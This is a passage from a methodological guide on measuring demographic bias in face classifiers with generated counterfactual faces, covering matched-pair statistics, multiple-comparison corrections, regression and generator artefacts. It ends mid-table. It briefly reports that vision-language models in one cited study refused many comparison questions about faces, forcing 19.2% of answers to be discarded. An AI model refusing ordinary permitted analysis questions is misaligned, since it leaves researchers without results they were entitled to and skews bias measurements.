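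*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) separates these two kinds of evidence. Its researchers ran three automatic measures of attractiveness on 26,382 faces generated from prompts for attractive or unattractive people. All three clearly distinguished the faces from the two types of prompt, which the researchers took as evidence that the measures respond to a change in the prompt. They tested separately whether the measures match human ratings.

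Using several classifiers helps when one of them influenced how the images were made. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) trained a generator with CLIP's scores as the reward, so a high CLIP score afterwards would be weak evidence of success. It therefore also reported results from FairFace and a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images), which it had kept out of training. It also tested CLIP on labelled photographs of real people. However, all the labels on the generated images were automatic.

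A vision-language model can label the same attributes as a human annotator, such as whether a face is smiling. Kupssinskü and colleagues had GPT-4o label all 1,200 of their images and found no statistically significant difference between its labels and those of either human annotator. They took this as a sign that the automatic and human evaluations were equivalent, but the lack of a significant difference does not establish equivalence. Their chi-squared test also compares only how many images received each label. If a person and a model each label 50 of 100 faces female, the totals match even if their labels differ for every face. Kupssinskü and colleagues also measured agreement image by image, which is more useful.

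Automatic checks for realism have a similar problem. *GANDiff FR* filters images with a classifier that tells real faces from synthetic ones with 98.2% accuracy. Every face in a synthetic test is synthetic, so that accuracy is weak evidence that the classifier can pick out the faces with a distorted mouth.

An automatic check is best used to decide which images people should look at first. In the smile test, a vision-language model unrelated to the detector could label all 4,000 images. Annotators would then check every image where the model's answer differs from the request, and 60 random images per cell from the rest. If they find several faults among those 60, the model misses too many faults for the tester to rely on it in that cell.

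### Removing faulty images without unbalancing the cells

If a tester removes a faulty image from only one cell, the cells no longer contain the same base faces. Suppose half the 500 base faces have broad smiles and half have faint ones, and the detector finds 98% of the broad smiles and 80% of the faint ones, for a detection rate of 89% in every cell. If the editor erases 100 of the faint smiles in one cell and the tester removes those images, 250 broad smiles and 150 faint ones remain. That cell's detection rate rises to 91.3%, the highest of any cell, because it has fewer difficult faces.

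Removing the whole matched set whenever one version is faulty keeps the cells comparable, but it also discards many good images. If each image has a 98% chance of passing, independently of the others, about 85% of the sets of eight remain, or 425 of 500. At 95%, only 66% remain, or about 332. When comparing just two cells, the tester can keep every base face whose versions in those two cells both pass, which at 95% leaves about 451 pairs.

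Another option is to replace the faulty images. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* discarded images in which software could not find a face and generated new ones until every combination of generator and emotion had 1,000. Rejections were most common for fear, because several generators often drew frightened people covering their faces with both hands. The final counts were equal, but the remaining fearful faces were those with the hands out of the way. Replacement can make a smile test easier in the same way if the editor keeps failing on faint smiles and the tester fills the gaps with new base faces. It is safer to retry the same base face up to a fixed limit, the same in every cell, and to drop the whole set if that fails.

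The rejection rates are worth publishing. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, annotators rejected 57% of the CelebA edits that turned women into men and 80% of those that turned men into women. The researchers started with equal numbers of each, so about two thirds of the remaining pairs began with a photograph of a woman. The flip rate for blond hair therefore mostly reflects edits that turned women into men, which a reader could not tell from the total of 230 pairs.

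## Calculating the gaps, with results from completed tests

Once people have checked the images, the tester runs the detector on them and compares its answers within each matched set. The arithmetic is simple, but two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same answers, depending on whether they use the matching and how they treat images for which the detector gave no answer.

### The gap between two cells

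Take the White women's and South Asian women's versions of the 500 smiling base faces, and suppose that all 1,000 images passed the check. The detector gives these answers (invented figures):

| | Smile found on the South Asian woman | Smile missed on the South Asian woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smile found on the White woman** | 430 | 40 | 470 |
| **Smile missed on the White woman** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
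| **Total** | 445 | 55 | 500 |

The detection rates are 94% and 89%, a gap of 5 percentage points. The gap depends only on the 55 base faces whose answer changed. With $b=40$ smiles found only in the first version, $c=15$ found only in the second, and $N=500$ base faces, the gap and its 95% confidence interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{N}\pm1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/N}}{N}=0.05\pm0.029$$

The interval runs from about 2 to 8 points. It accounts for random variation in the 500 base faces the generator produced, but not for faulty images or for differences between generated and real faces.

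McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if perceived ethnicity made no difference. Each of the 55 changed answers would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{25^2}{55}=11.4$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00075. Researchers often use the test to compare two classifiers on the same data, as *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of ways to evaluate clinical AI, describes. Here one classifier answers for two versions of the same face.

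Statistical software offers several versions of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. At the 5% level, the "exact" version's rate of false findings never exceeded 3.7%, but this caution also makes it miss more real differences. The ordinary version above had a rate over 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never over 5.4%. The *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, never exceeded 5% and was almost as good as the ordinary version at finding real differences.

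Fagerland and colleagues therefore advise against reporting both the exact version and the ordinary version with a "continuity correction". In the smile example the choice hardly matters, since the mid-p value is 0.0007 and the exact value is 0.0010. It matters more when few answers change. In a medical study they reanalysed, only 22 of 161 patients changed status, and the p-value was 0.033 with the ordinary version and 0.053 with the exact one.

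Ignoring the matching is a bigger mistake. Treating the 1,000 images as unrelated faces would give the same 5-point gap, but with a p-value of about 0.005.

### Correcting for many comparisons

With 28 pairs of cells to compare, the tester needs a stricter threshold than 0.05. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The result for White and South Asian women is below this threshold with matching (p = 0.00075) but not without it (p = 0.005), so the tester can report this gap only by using matching.

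The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false findings among the reported gaps, rather than the chance of even one. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05\times k/28$. The tester then finds the largest p-value that is below its limit and accepts that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.00075, 0.003 and 0.005, and the rest are above 0.05. The first three limits are 0.0018, 0.0036 and 0.0054, so all three gaps pass, while Bonferroni would accept only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for cells that need a closer look, but Bonferroni is safer for a public statement about one particular pair.

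Either way, the tester has to count every comparison. If the tester also used the same images to test a glasses detector and a hat detector, there would be 84 comparisons, the Bonferroni limit would fall to 0.0006, and the smile gap would no longer be statistically significant.

Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even a tiny gap can remain statistically significant after a strict correction. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues, 2025) tested five programs that try to distinguish generated faces from real ones. It looked for gaps linked to 25 facial attributes, using faces from two generators, and required a p-value below 0.00004 in each of the 250 tests. Many attributes still had significant gaps, but the design included four images of each of 46,656 combinations of attributes. With so many images, the size of a gap is more informative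 than its significance. The design also gives every combination equal weight, so a bearded child in heavy make-up counts as much as a combination that is common in real photographs.

### Scores and thresholds

Denton and colleagues measured changes in both the classifier's answers and the scores behind them. If $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's score for an image, between 0 and 1, and $x_i'$ is the altered version of the same face, the average change in score is

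$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x_i')-f(x_i)\right]$$

Replacing scores of at least 0.5 with 1 and all other scores with 0 gives the change in the share of faces that the classifier calls smiling. Opposite changes cancel out, so Denton and colleagues also counted changes from "smiling" to "not smiling" separately from those in the other direction.

In one test, moving faces through a GAN's latent space changed a classifier's smile scores roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Scores changed more for faces that started between 0.3 and 0.7. A detection gap therefore depends partly on how many borderline smiles a test contains. Suppose a change of apparent ethnicity lowers every smile score by 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, only faces that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 change from "smiling" to "not smiling". The detection rate falls by 10 percentage points if 10% of the faces are in that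 range, but by only 2 points if 2% are.

Denton and colleagues' classifier changed some of its answers when they altered apparent age, make-up, stubble or hair colour, although the mouths looked nearly the same. Make-up was a plausible cause of errors on real photographs too. The classifier missed 4.1% of smiles on heavily made-up faces and wrongly reported smiles on 19.0% of the unsmiling ones. On other faces, those rates were 9.8% and 12.3%. The researchers could not use the generated faces to confirm that make-up was the cause, because the make-up direction sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. They inspected the images themselves and left a large check with other people to future work. Their study introduced a useful way to measure changes, but it doesn't settle how much any single feature mattered to the classifier.

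A tester who wants a result that does not depend on one threshold can average the detection gap over all of them, as Lamsaf and colleagues did. For scores $S$ between 0 and 1, the average over all thresholds $t$ equals the difference in mean score:

$$\int_0^1\left[P(S\ge t\mid a)-P(S\ge t\mid b)\right]dt=E[S\mid a]-E[S\mid b]$$

This average can be zero even when there is a large gap at the threshold the product uses. Suppose every smiling face in one cell scores 0.7, while in another cell half score 0.4 and half score 1.0. The mean is 0.7 in both, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector finds all the smiles in the first cell and only half of those in the second. The tester should therefore report the gap at the product's threshold as well as the difference in mean score.

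The threshold can also cause a gap. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two classifiers that label faces as male or female. At a threshold of 0.5, most errors were on female faces, but the threshold that minimised errors overall was 0.8. Some of the difference in errors between the sexes may therefore have come from a poorly chosen threshold.

Models that answer in words often give no score, but a tester can ask the same question several times and use the fraction of replies that give a particular answer as the score. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question 12 times, using three random seeds for each of four prompt arrangements. They averaged the changes for each base face before testing for significance.

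### Adjusting for other differences

Even after a careful check, the two versions of a face may differ in ways that affect the detector. If annotators have rated these differences, the tester can adjust for them.

Suppose the annotators rated the smile as equally strong in both versions of 400 of the 500 base faces, and as slightly fainter on the South Asian woman in the other 100. The 55 changed answers divide as follows (invented figures):

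| Smile strength | Base faces | Found only on the White woman | Found only on the South Asian woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 400 | 26 | 13 | 3.3 points |
| Fainter on the South Asian woman | 100 | 14 | 2 | 12 points |
| All | 500 | 40 | 15 | 5 points |

About a third of the gap disappears when the smiles are equally strong. The remaining gap is 3.3 points, with an interval of about 0.2 to 6.3 and a p-value of 0.04, which is no longer significant after correcting for 28 comparisons. There is still some evidence of a gap, but much less than in the first calculation.

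Splitting the faces in this way becomes impractical when there are many differences, because some groups end up with only a few faces. *Regression* handles them together. Balakrishnan and colleagues used logistic regression, which models the probability $p$ of an error as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$$

Each $x_j$ is 1 if the face has a certain feature, such as dark skin or short hair, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in the log odds of an error when that feature is present and the others stay the same. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a 5% error rate to 9.5% and a 50% error rate to 67%. The gap in percentage points therefore depends on the error rate without the feature as well as on the coefficient.

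Balakrishnan and colleagues give three conditions for reading a coefficient as the effect of a feature:

- **The model has the right form.** The formula above assumes that dark skin changes the log odds by the same amount for women and men. If it raises errors for women and lowers them for men, the coefficient may be close to zero.
- **No relevant feature is missing.** A tester can adjust for faint smiles only if someone has rated them.
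- **No included feature is a result of the one under study.** If the test asks about perceived ethnicity as a whole, adjusting for the shape of the nose and lips removes part of the effect that the tester wants to measure.

A regression must also account for the matching. Kolli and colleagues used a *mixed-effects model*, which gives every base face its own starting level. The alternative is a *bootstrap* that resamples whole base faces. The tester draws 500 base faces at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap from all their versions. The tester does this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* resampled its source photographs in this way. Resampling individual images would separate versions of the same face and could give the wrong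 interval.

### Why photographs and generated faces disagreed about skin colour

The best-known use of such a regression contradicted the evidence from photographs. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained their two classifiers on different collections of photographs, CelebA and FairFace. When they tested both on their own copy of the parliament portraits from *Gender Shades*, the classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on any other group, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, the pattern by skin colour disappeared. The same two classifiers gave both results, so the disagreement cannot come from using different classifiers.

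The regression used 5,335 generated images of adults and 17 yes-or-no variables. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all significantly affected the errors, while skin colour had a negligible effect. Hair length affected the errors for women but hardly at all for men. The difference between the sexes was fairly steady among adults up to middle age but changed for children, teenagers and older people. The classifier trained on CelebA often labelled baby boys as female.

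Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the link between hair length and skin colour in the portraits. As a remedy, they would add training photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, rather than more photographs of darker-skinned women in general.

The portraits include too few light-skinned women with short hair to test this explanation well. The official portraits of members of parliament from African and Nordic countries may also differ in ways that nobody labelled, such as lighting.

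The generated faces also have weaknesses. The generator added earrings to some darker-skinned women, which would help a classifier that treats earrings as a sign of a woman and could hide a real difficulty with these women's faces. It also added beards to some long-haired men, which probably explains why long hair did not seem to cause errors on men. Annotators had rated facial hair, though not earrings, so the regression could account for the beards.

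Removing the faces of ambiguous gender could have had a similar effect. A classifier is especially likely to get those faces wrong, so if darker-skinned women were overrepresented among them, removing them would have lowered that group's error rate. The single coefficient for skin colour might also have averaged out opposite effects on women and men, but this is less of a worry because the researchers also compared the groups separately and found no consistent pattern by skin tone.

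There is strong evidence that hair length contributed to the errors on the portraits, since it caused errors on generated women when other features stayed roughly the same. The evidence that skin colour had no effect is weaker, because it depends on there being no hidden differences, and the researchers found one, in earrings. Labelling the earrings and repeating the regression would be an easy way to check.

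### Faces that the software fails to process

Many systems locate a face before analysing it. If a system fails to find a face, it makes no prediction, and an analyst who drops those images may miss the largest gap in the test.

Taati and colleagues found large gaps of this kind when they ran FaceReader on their SynPAIN images. They also tested PwCT, a pain detector that compares a person's expression with a neutral picture of the same person. They measured its AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen pain image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pain. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

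| Group | FaceReader found no face | AUROC of the pain detector |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% | 0.697 |
| South Asian | 6.0% | 0.667 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.2% | 0.721 |
| White | 1.0% | 0.690 |
| East Asian | 0.8% | 0.708 |
| Men | 6.6% | 0.670 |
| Women | 2.0% | 0.749 |
| Aged 75 to 93 | 6.8% | 0.663 |
| Aged 20 to 35 | 1.2% | 0.729 |

FaceReader failed on 11.4% of Black faces and 1.0% of White faces. The odds of failure were 13 times as high for Black faces, with a confidence interval of 8 to 21. After a Bonferroni correction, failure rates differed significantly between every pair of ethnic groups except White and East Asian. The tests treat the images as independent, although each invented person appears in two images, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. This hardly matters for a gap as large as the one between Black and White faces.

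The pain detector, by contrast, did slightly better on Black faces than on White faces, and worst on South Asian faces. The two programs are unrelated rather than stages of one system, but the table shows that results for a group can be poor on one task and about average on another.

When the first stage of a system fails to process an image, the later stages can't use it. Suppose a pain detector relied on FaceReader, which failed on 29.9% of pain images of Black people and 3.6% of those of White people, and recognised pain in 80% of the remaining images for both groups. It would recognise pain in 56% of all the images of Black people and 77% of all those of White people. Excluding the failures from the analysis would hide the 21-percentage-point gap that patients would experience. The tester should report the share of images that the system processed, the pain detection rate among those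 images, and the rate among all images.

Models that answer in words may refuse to answer. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* asked its models to choose between two versions of a photograph, showed each pair in both orders, and discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mainly because of refusals. The share of comparisons kept varied only modestly by race overall, but it varied more for the question of which person would be more comfortable to approach. The discarded answers may therefore have affected the results for that question most.

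#### Which of the pain detector's gaps are solid

Taati and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the AUROC differences between groups, but the numbers of images allow a rough estimate. The gap of 0.079 between women and men has an interval of about 0.05 to 0.11, so chance probably does not explain it. The largest gap between ethnic groups, 0.054 between Middle Eastern and South Asian faces, has an interval of about 0.01 to 0.10 and a p-value of about 0.015. This p-value is above the 0.005 threshold that a Bonferroni correction sets for the ten pairs of ethnic groups, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

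A gap could also arise because the generator drew pain less clearly on some faces. Another experiment by Taati and colleagues helps to check this. They trained a new model of the same design on SynPAIN itself and tested it on images it had not seen. Its AUROC was 0.723 for men and 0.728 for women, so the men's images were not much harder to classify. This suggests that the original detector's difficulty with men came from its training. One of that detector's two training collections had annotated videos of 95 older adults, 74 of them women.

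The new model still had an age gap, scoring 0.692 on older faces and 0.755 on younger ones, even though SynPAIN contains more older people. Wrinkles may make pain harder to see on older faces, or the generator may have drawn pain less distinctly on them. Distinguishing these explanations would require ratings of how strong the pain looks on each face, which SynPAIN lacks.

AUROC also misses one kind of bias. If a detector gave every man, in pain or not, a score 0.2 too low, the ranking among men would stay the same and so would their AUROC. But a hospital that used one alarm threshold for everybody would miss more men in pain. The detection gap at that threshold would show this difference.

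### When the effects of sex and ethnicity combine

The pain detector's unremarkable AUROC of 0.708 for East Asian faces combines very different results by age. It was 0.779 for younger people, the highest of the five groups at that age, and 0.623 for older people, the lowest. For South Asian faces, the AUROC was lower for younger people (0.654) than for older people (0.690).

An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one attribute depends on another. In the smile test, the tester can calculate it as the difference between two gaps. The detector found 94% of smiles on White women and 89% on South Asian women, a gap of 5 points. If it finds 93% on White men and 82% on South Asian men, the gap among men is 11 points and the interaction is 6 points. Matching helps here too. For each base face, the tester subtracts the men's difference from the women's, then calculates the average and its interval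 from the 500 values. The interval will usually be wider than the one for either gap, because it includes the uncertainty of both. If the two gaps are equally uncertain and unrelated, the tester needs about twice as many base faces to measure the interaction as precisely as one gap.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. FaceReader failed more often on men in every ethnic group, but the comparison looks very different in percentage points and in odds:

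| Group | Failures, men | Failures, women | Difference | Odds ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18.8% | 4.8% | 14.0 points | 4.6 |
| South Asian | 7.4% | 4.6% | 2.8 points | 1.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 4.3% | 0.3% | 4.0 points | 13.5 |
| White | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.8 points | 19.6 |
| East Asian | 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.3 points | 7.8 |

Being male made by far the most difference among Black faces in percentage points, but it made the most difference among White faces in odds. The odds ratio for White faces depends on a single failure among White women, and its interval runs from 2.6 to 147. Taati and colleagues used logistic regression to confirm that the effect of sex varied between ethnic groups ($p<0.001$), but that test compares odds. Percentage points are usually more useful for a decision about a product because they show how many more people the system fails.

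Kolli and colleagues edited one feature at a time on 500 generated faces and had six models choose between descriptions such as "wealthy" and "poor". They found opposite effects for men and women. Long hair lowered the share of favourable answers by 2.1 points for men and raised it by 0.6 points for women, while multiple piercings lowered it by 2.3 points for men and raised it by 1.1 points for women. Averaged over both sexes, piercings seemed to have almost no effect.

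### Sex and race compared with expression, lighting and pose

A gap of 5 points is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of something ordinary, such as a change of lighting. Hausladen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for CLIP using CausalFace, their set of 18,000 synthetic faces. To study social judgement, they measured how closely CLIP associates each face with words such as "friendly", "competent" or "powerless", grouped into eight dimensions from social psychology.

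For each face they subtracted the similarity to a neutral phrase from the similarity to the phrase with the adjective:

$$\Delta=\cos(\text{face},\ \text{“a photo of a friendly person”})-\cos(\text{face},\ \text{“a photo of a person”})$$

This removes the tendency of some faces to score higher with any phrase about a person. The researchers then drew pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and recorded the absolute value of the change in $\Delta$. They did this 1,000 times for each of the eight dimensions, which gave 8,000 values per attribute.

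Smiling changed CLIP's judgements more than age did ($p<0.001$). The effects of lighting and age did not differ significantly ($p=0.06$), and the researchers concluded that lighting matters as much as age. Overall, they found that expression, lighting and pose caused about as much variation as race, gender and age.

A p-value of 0.06 does not prove that two effects are equal. It also has an unusual meaning here, because the 8,000 values come from repeated draws on the same 100 base faces. Drawing 80,000 values would make the p-value smaller without adding any new faces. A confidence interval for the difference, from a bootstrap that resamples the base faces, would show how similar the two effects are.

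The comparison also depends on how much each attribute varies. In CausalFace, expressions range from a frown to a broad smile, and the lighting includes light from below, which is rare in ordinary photographs. A narrower range of expressions and more natural lighting would reduce the effects of smiling and lighting, while the effect of changing a face from male to female would stay the same.

Two attributes can change CLIP's scores by the same amount even when only one of them makes its assessment of a person more or less favourable, so the direction of the changes matters too. Changes in lighting and pose mostly raised or lowered the scores for favourable and unfavourable descriptions together. For lighting, the average correlation between opposite descriptions was 0.93. Hausladen and colleagues interpret this as a change in how easily CLIP can read the face. A broader smile, by contrast,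 made CLIP's assessment more favourable, with the scores for words such as "powerful" and "powerless" moving in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.99).

The effect of smiling also depended on race and gender. Frowning Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group, and the most broadly smiling Black women had the highest. A test using only smiling faces would therefore have found that CLIP favoured Black women on this measure, the opposite of what a test using only frowning faces would have found. These results are averages over 100 base faces at each level of smiling, for one version of CLIP, so they are a good reason to test several expressions but a weak basis for claims about other models.

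Kolli and colleagues' newer study also found stronger influences than sex and ethnicity. They measured how much the average share of favourable answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied between groups. Across the six models, the standard deviation was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. This comparison is less controlled than Hausladen and colleagues', because the base faces of different groups were unrelated invented people. Only the edited versions of each face formed matched sets. Facial hair raised the share of favourable answers by 4.2 points on average, make-up by 3.7 and eyewear by 3.5. Clothing had the largest effect, 4.6 points, but the clothing images showed the whole body instead of the head and shoulders, so the wider view may have contributed.

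Like FOCUS, both studies measure how strongly a feature influences a model's judgements. In a smile test, the tester can compare errors instead. Suppose dim lighting lowers the detection rate by 12 points in every cell, while changing the faces from White women to South Asian women lowers it by 5 points. Improving detection in dim light would prevent more missed smiles overall, but it might not change the 5-point gap.

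## Differences introduced by the image generator

A generator can create a gap in detection rates that isn't caused by sex or ethnicity. Suppose it blurs the mouth in 30% of the South Asian women's images but only 5% of the White women's, and a blurred mouth lowers the detection rate by 20 points in both groups (all figures invented). The blur alone produces a gap of (0.30 − 0.05) × 20 = 5 points, as large as the gap between these two groups in the smile test.

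In general, suppose a feature appears in a share $u_a$ of one cell's images and $u_b$ of another's, and changes the detection rate by $\delta$. Then

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{gap on properly matched faces}+\delta\,(u_a-u_b)$$

The last term can also hide a gap. If the generator gives half of the South Asian women and none of the White women a more open mouth, and an open mouth raises the detection rate by 10 points, a detector that is really 5 points worse on South Asian women will show the same detection rate for both groups. The formula assumes that the feature has the same effect in both cells, and each additional feature adds another term.

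### Changes that nobody asked for

The beards and earrings in Balakrishnan and colleagues' images are typical examples. The researchers suggest that long-haired men in the training photographs tended to have beards, or that the editing method introduced the link between long hair and beards. The earrings were a harder problem because, without ratings of them, no statistical method could separate their effect from that of skin colour.

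A smile detector could have the same problem with lipstick. Suppose the editor adds lipstick to 60% of the White women and 20% of the South Asian women, and nobody records it. The detector finds 94% and 89% of the smiles. At least two explanations fit these results (invented figures):

- The detector treats both groups equally, but lipstick raises its detection rate from 86.5% to 99%.
- Lipstick has no effect, and the detector misses more smiles on South Asian women.

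The tester records only the cell and the detector's answer for each image, and these records would be the same in both cases. A regression can divide the gap only among the recorded features, so it attributes all 5 points to ethnicity. Adding more base faces would only narrow the confidence interval around the same 5 points.

If the tester notices the lipstick later, annotators can label it then. But if every White woman wore lipstick and no South Asian woman did, labels could not separate the effect of lipstick from that of ethnicity. The tester would have to make new images, some with lipstick and some without it in each cell. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly suggest having people rate earrings so that the generator can hold them constant in the next set of images. They also point out that earrings may be part of what makes a face look female in some cultures. Whether a change is an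 error therefore depends on which features the tester decided to hold fixed.

Unintended changes can be very common. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, replaced the people in photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, with generated men and women. They used *inpainting*, in which a generator redraws a selected area of a picture and leaves the rest unchanged. People then compared the new and original versions of 300 photographs. When the researchers picked the new version at random, people judged objects held by or near the person to be similar in only 9% of cases, and the objects' colours in 7%.

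The researchers also generated 30 versions for each group and automatically kept the one that best matched the caption, the original objects and the original colours. This raised the figures to 57% for objects and 46% for colours. Portraits against a plain background have fewer objects to alter, and newer editors may do better. Still, making several versions of each face and keeping the one that changes least outside the face is an easy precaution, although it cannot remove a change that appears in every version.

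### When asking for an emotion changes who appears

A generator may also associate the concept itself with certain groups. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* examined this in 56,000 faces from eight generators. The prompts asked for a portrait of a person, or of a happy, sad, surprised, fearful, disgusted or angry person, without naming a sex, race or age. FairFace then labelled the faces.

For each emotion, the researchers calculated the share of faces that would have to change demographic category to match the mix in the neutral portraits. Averaged over the eight generators and over sex, race and age, this share was 48% for anger, 38% for disgust and 17% for happiness. Asking for disgust raised the proportion of White faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and lowered that of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. Asking for anger lowered the proportion of people aged 20 to 39 from 80.3% to 40.4% and raised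 that of people aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%. Men made up about 58% of the neutral faces, but 73.9% of the sad ones and 79.5% of the surprised ones.

These shifts would invalidate a test that used the prompt "an angry person" and sorted the faces into groups afterwards. The Asian groups would contain very few faces. Many of the angry faces would also be middle-aged and most of the neutral ones young, so a difference between the detection and false-alarm rates could come from age.

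Naming the group in the prompt seems to prevent most of the problem. When the researchers specified sex, race and age in the prompt, FairFace's labels matched the requested sex at least 97% of the time for every emotion. The association could still have subtler effects, since an angry face can look older or more masculine without moving into another category. The risk is smaller for a smile test than for a test of anger or pain, because happiness changed the mix least. But in six of the eight generators, happiness still changed the combined mix of sex, race and age by more than the researchers' threshold for a practically important difference.

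This study shows which people the generators draw when asked for an emotion. The researchers did not measure how clearly the faces show that emotion, so their results don't establish whether a generator draws weaker smiles on some groups. This separate problem could occur even if every cell contained the right faces. Suppose 20% of the White women's smiles and 40% of the South Asian women's are faint, and the detector finds 99% of broad smiles and 75% of faint ones in both groups. It would then detect 94.2% of the White women's smiles and 89.4% of the South Asian women's, a gap of almost 5 points caused entirely by how the generator drew the smiles.

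A generator could learn such a difference from its training photographs. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that smiling was correlated with sex in several photograph collections, including the one used to train their generator. There is also evidence that edits succeed more often on some groups than on others. In *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) generated faces of White, Black, East Asian and Indian men and women, then edited them to look older or younger or to add a smile, sunglasses or facial hair. In one set of images, people judged 80.7% of the edits to Indian faces correct, but 51.2% of those to White faces.

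These percentages combine all five edits, so they do not show whether the smile edit succeeded unevenly across groups. If smiles alone had succeeded at those rates, a detector that finds 90% of real smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 5% of other faces would have shown a false gap of 25 points. In another set of images, the rates for the four groups were closer, ranging from 83.8% to 90.3%. Because results vary between sets, a tester needs ratings of smile strength for the images in the test, even if the same generator did well in an earlier test.

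### Faces that are drawn better for some groups

Blurred skin, crooked teeth or a distorted mouth can make a smile harder to detect. Subtle faults may matter too, since Balakrishnan and colleagues note that small changes to an image, even ones people hardly notice, can alter a classifier's output.

Rosenberg and colleagues used two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision, a model derived from Stable Diffusion. The prompts contained names of celebrities or invented people, which influenced the sex and ethnicity of the generated faces. They asked people to rate image quality from 1 to 5, before and after the edits. Each of the three surveys covered 120 faces and 600 edits, with about three ratings per edit.

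| Images | Measure | East Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision, invented people | Quality before editing | 4.46 | 4.40 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| | Quality lost in editing | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Realistic Vision, celebrities | Quality before editing | 4.25 | 4.24 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| | Quality lost in editing | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, celebrities | Quality before editing | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.11 | 4.04 |
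| | Quality lost in editing | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that images of majority groups received higher ratings, but the table gives little support for this as a general rule. White faces had the highest initial quality in one set and the lowest in another. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the differences between groups were not statistically clear.

Editing produced the largest difference. In Realistic Vision's images, White celebrities lost 0.59 points and Black celebrities only 0.09, so the edited White faces ended up about 0.65 points lower than the edited Black faces. Checking only the base faces would have missed this difference.

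Rosenberg and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of how unbalanced training data affects a generator. Suppose one group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population but $\beta$ of the training photographs. They argue that, even with a very large number of photographs, the distance between the generator's distribution of faces and the true one will probably exceed

$$\frac{|\alpha-\beta|}{2}H^2$$

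where $H^2$ measures how different the two groups' images are. This explains why a generator would produce the wrong proportions of people. It does not explain why one group's faces would look worse, because with enough photographs the model in the proof learns each group's appearance correctly. A tester who sets the number of faces in every cell also avoids the problem of wrong proportions. Their experiment with a GAN trained on CelebA, where more than 58% of the people are women, is more relevant to quality: the better faces were mostly female and the poorer ones mostly male.

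These generators are old, so the differences may not be the same size in the editors available in late 2026. But newer editors can also degrade some groups' portraits more than others. For example, Seo and colleagues found in 2026 that editors lightened the skin in Black and Indian portraits much more often than in White ones.

The obvious check is to compare human ratings of realism cell by cell. Automatic measures are poor substitutes. Rosenberg and colleagues tested one that uses CLIP to judge whether an edit worked, and its rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.09 and 0.35 in the three sets.

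If image quality differs between groups, the tester can estimate how much this matters by making the better images worse. Suppose South Asian women's images score 0.4 points lower for realism than White women's, and the detection rate for them is 5 percentage points lower. The tester blurs the White women's images until their realism ratings also fall by 0.4 points, then runs the detector again. If the detection rate falls by only 1 percentage point, such blur cannot explain the 5-point gap. Another fault that lowers the ratings equally, such as misshapen teeth, might have a larger effect.

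### Traces of editing

Even a convincing edit can leave traces, such as an unusual texture in the redrawn area. Hirota and colleagues found that models can learn to use these traces as a clue to sex. They trained two models that list the objects in a picture (ResNet-50 and Swin-T) and two that write captions (ClipCap and BLIP-2) on each of three datasets. The first contained only the original COCO photographs. The second added an inpainted version of each photograph showing the other sex. The third replaced each photograph with two inpainted versions, one showing a man and one showing a woman.

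To find out whether the models had learned to use the traces, the researchers made a new set of test pictures by redrawing a random body part, such as a hand, in each one. The sex of the person stayed the same, and both the old and new test sets contained 2.3 men for every woman. A model that ignores the traces should therefore report about the same ratio of men to women in both. The table shows how much the reported ratio changed:

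| Model | Trained on original photographs | Trained on photographs plus edits for the other sex | Trained only on edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
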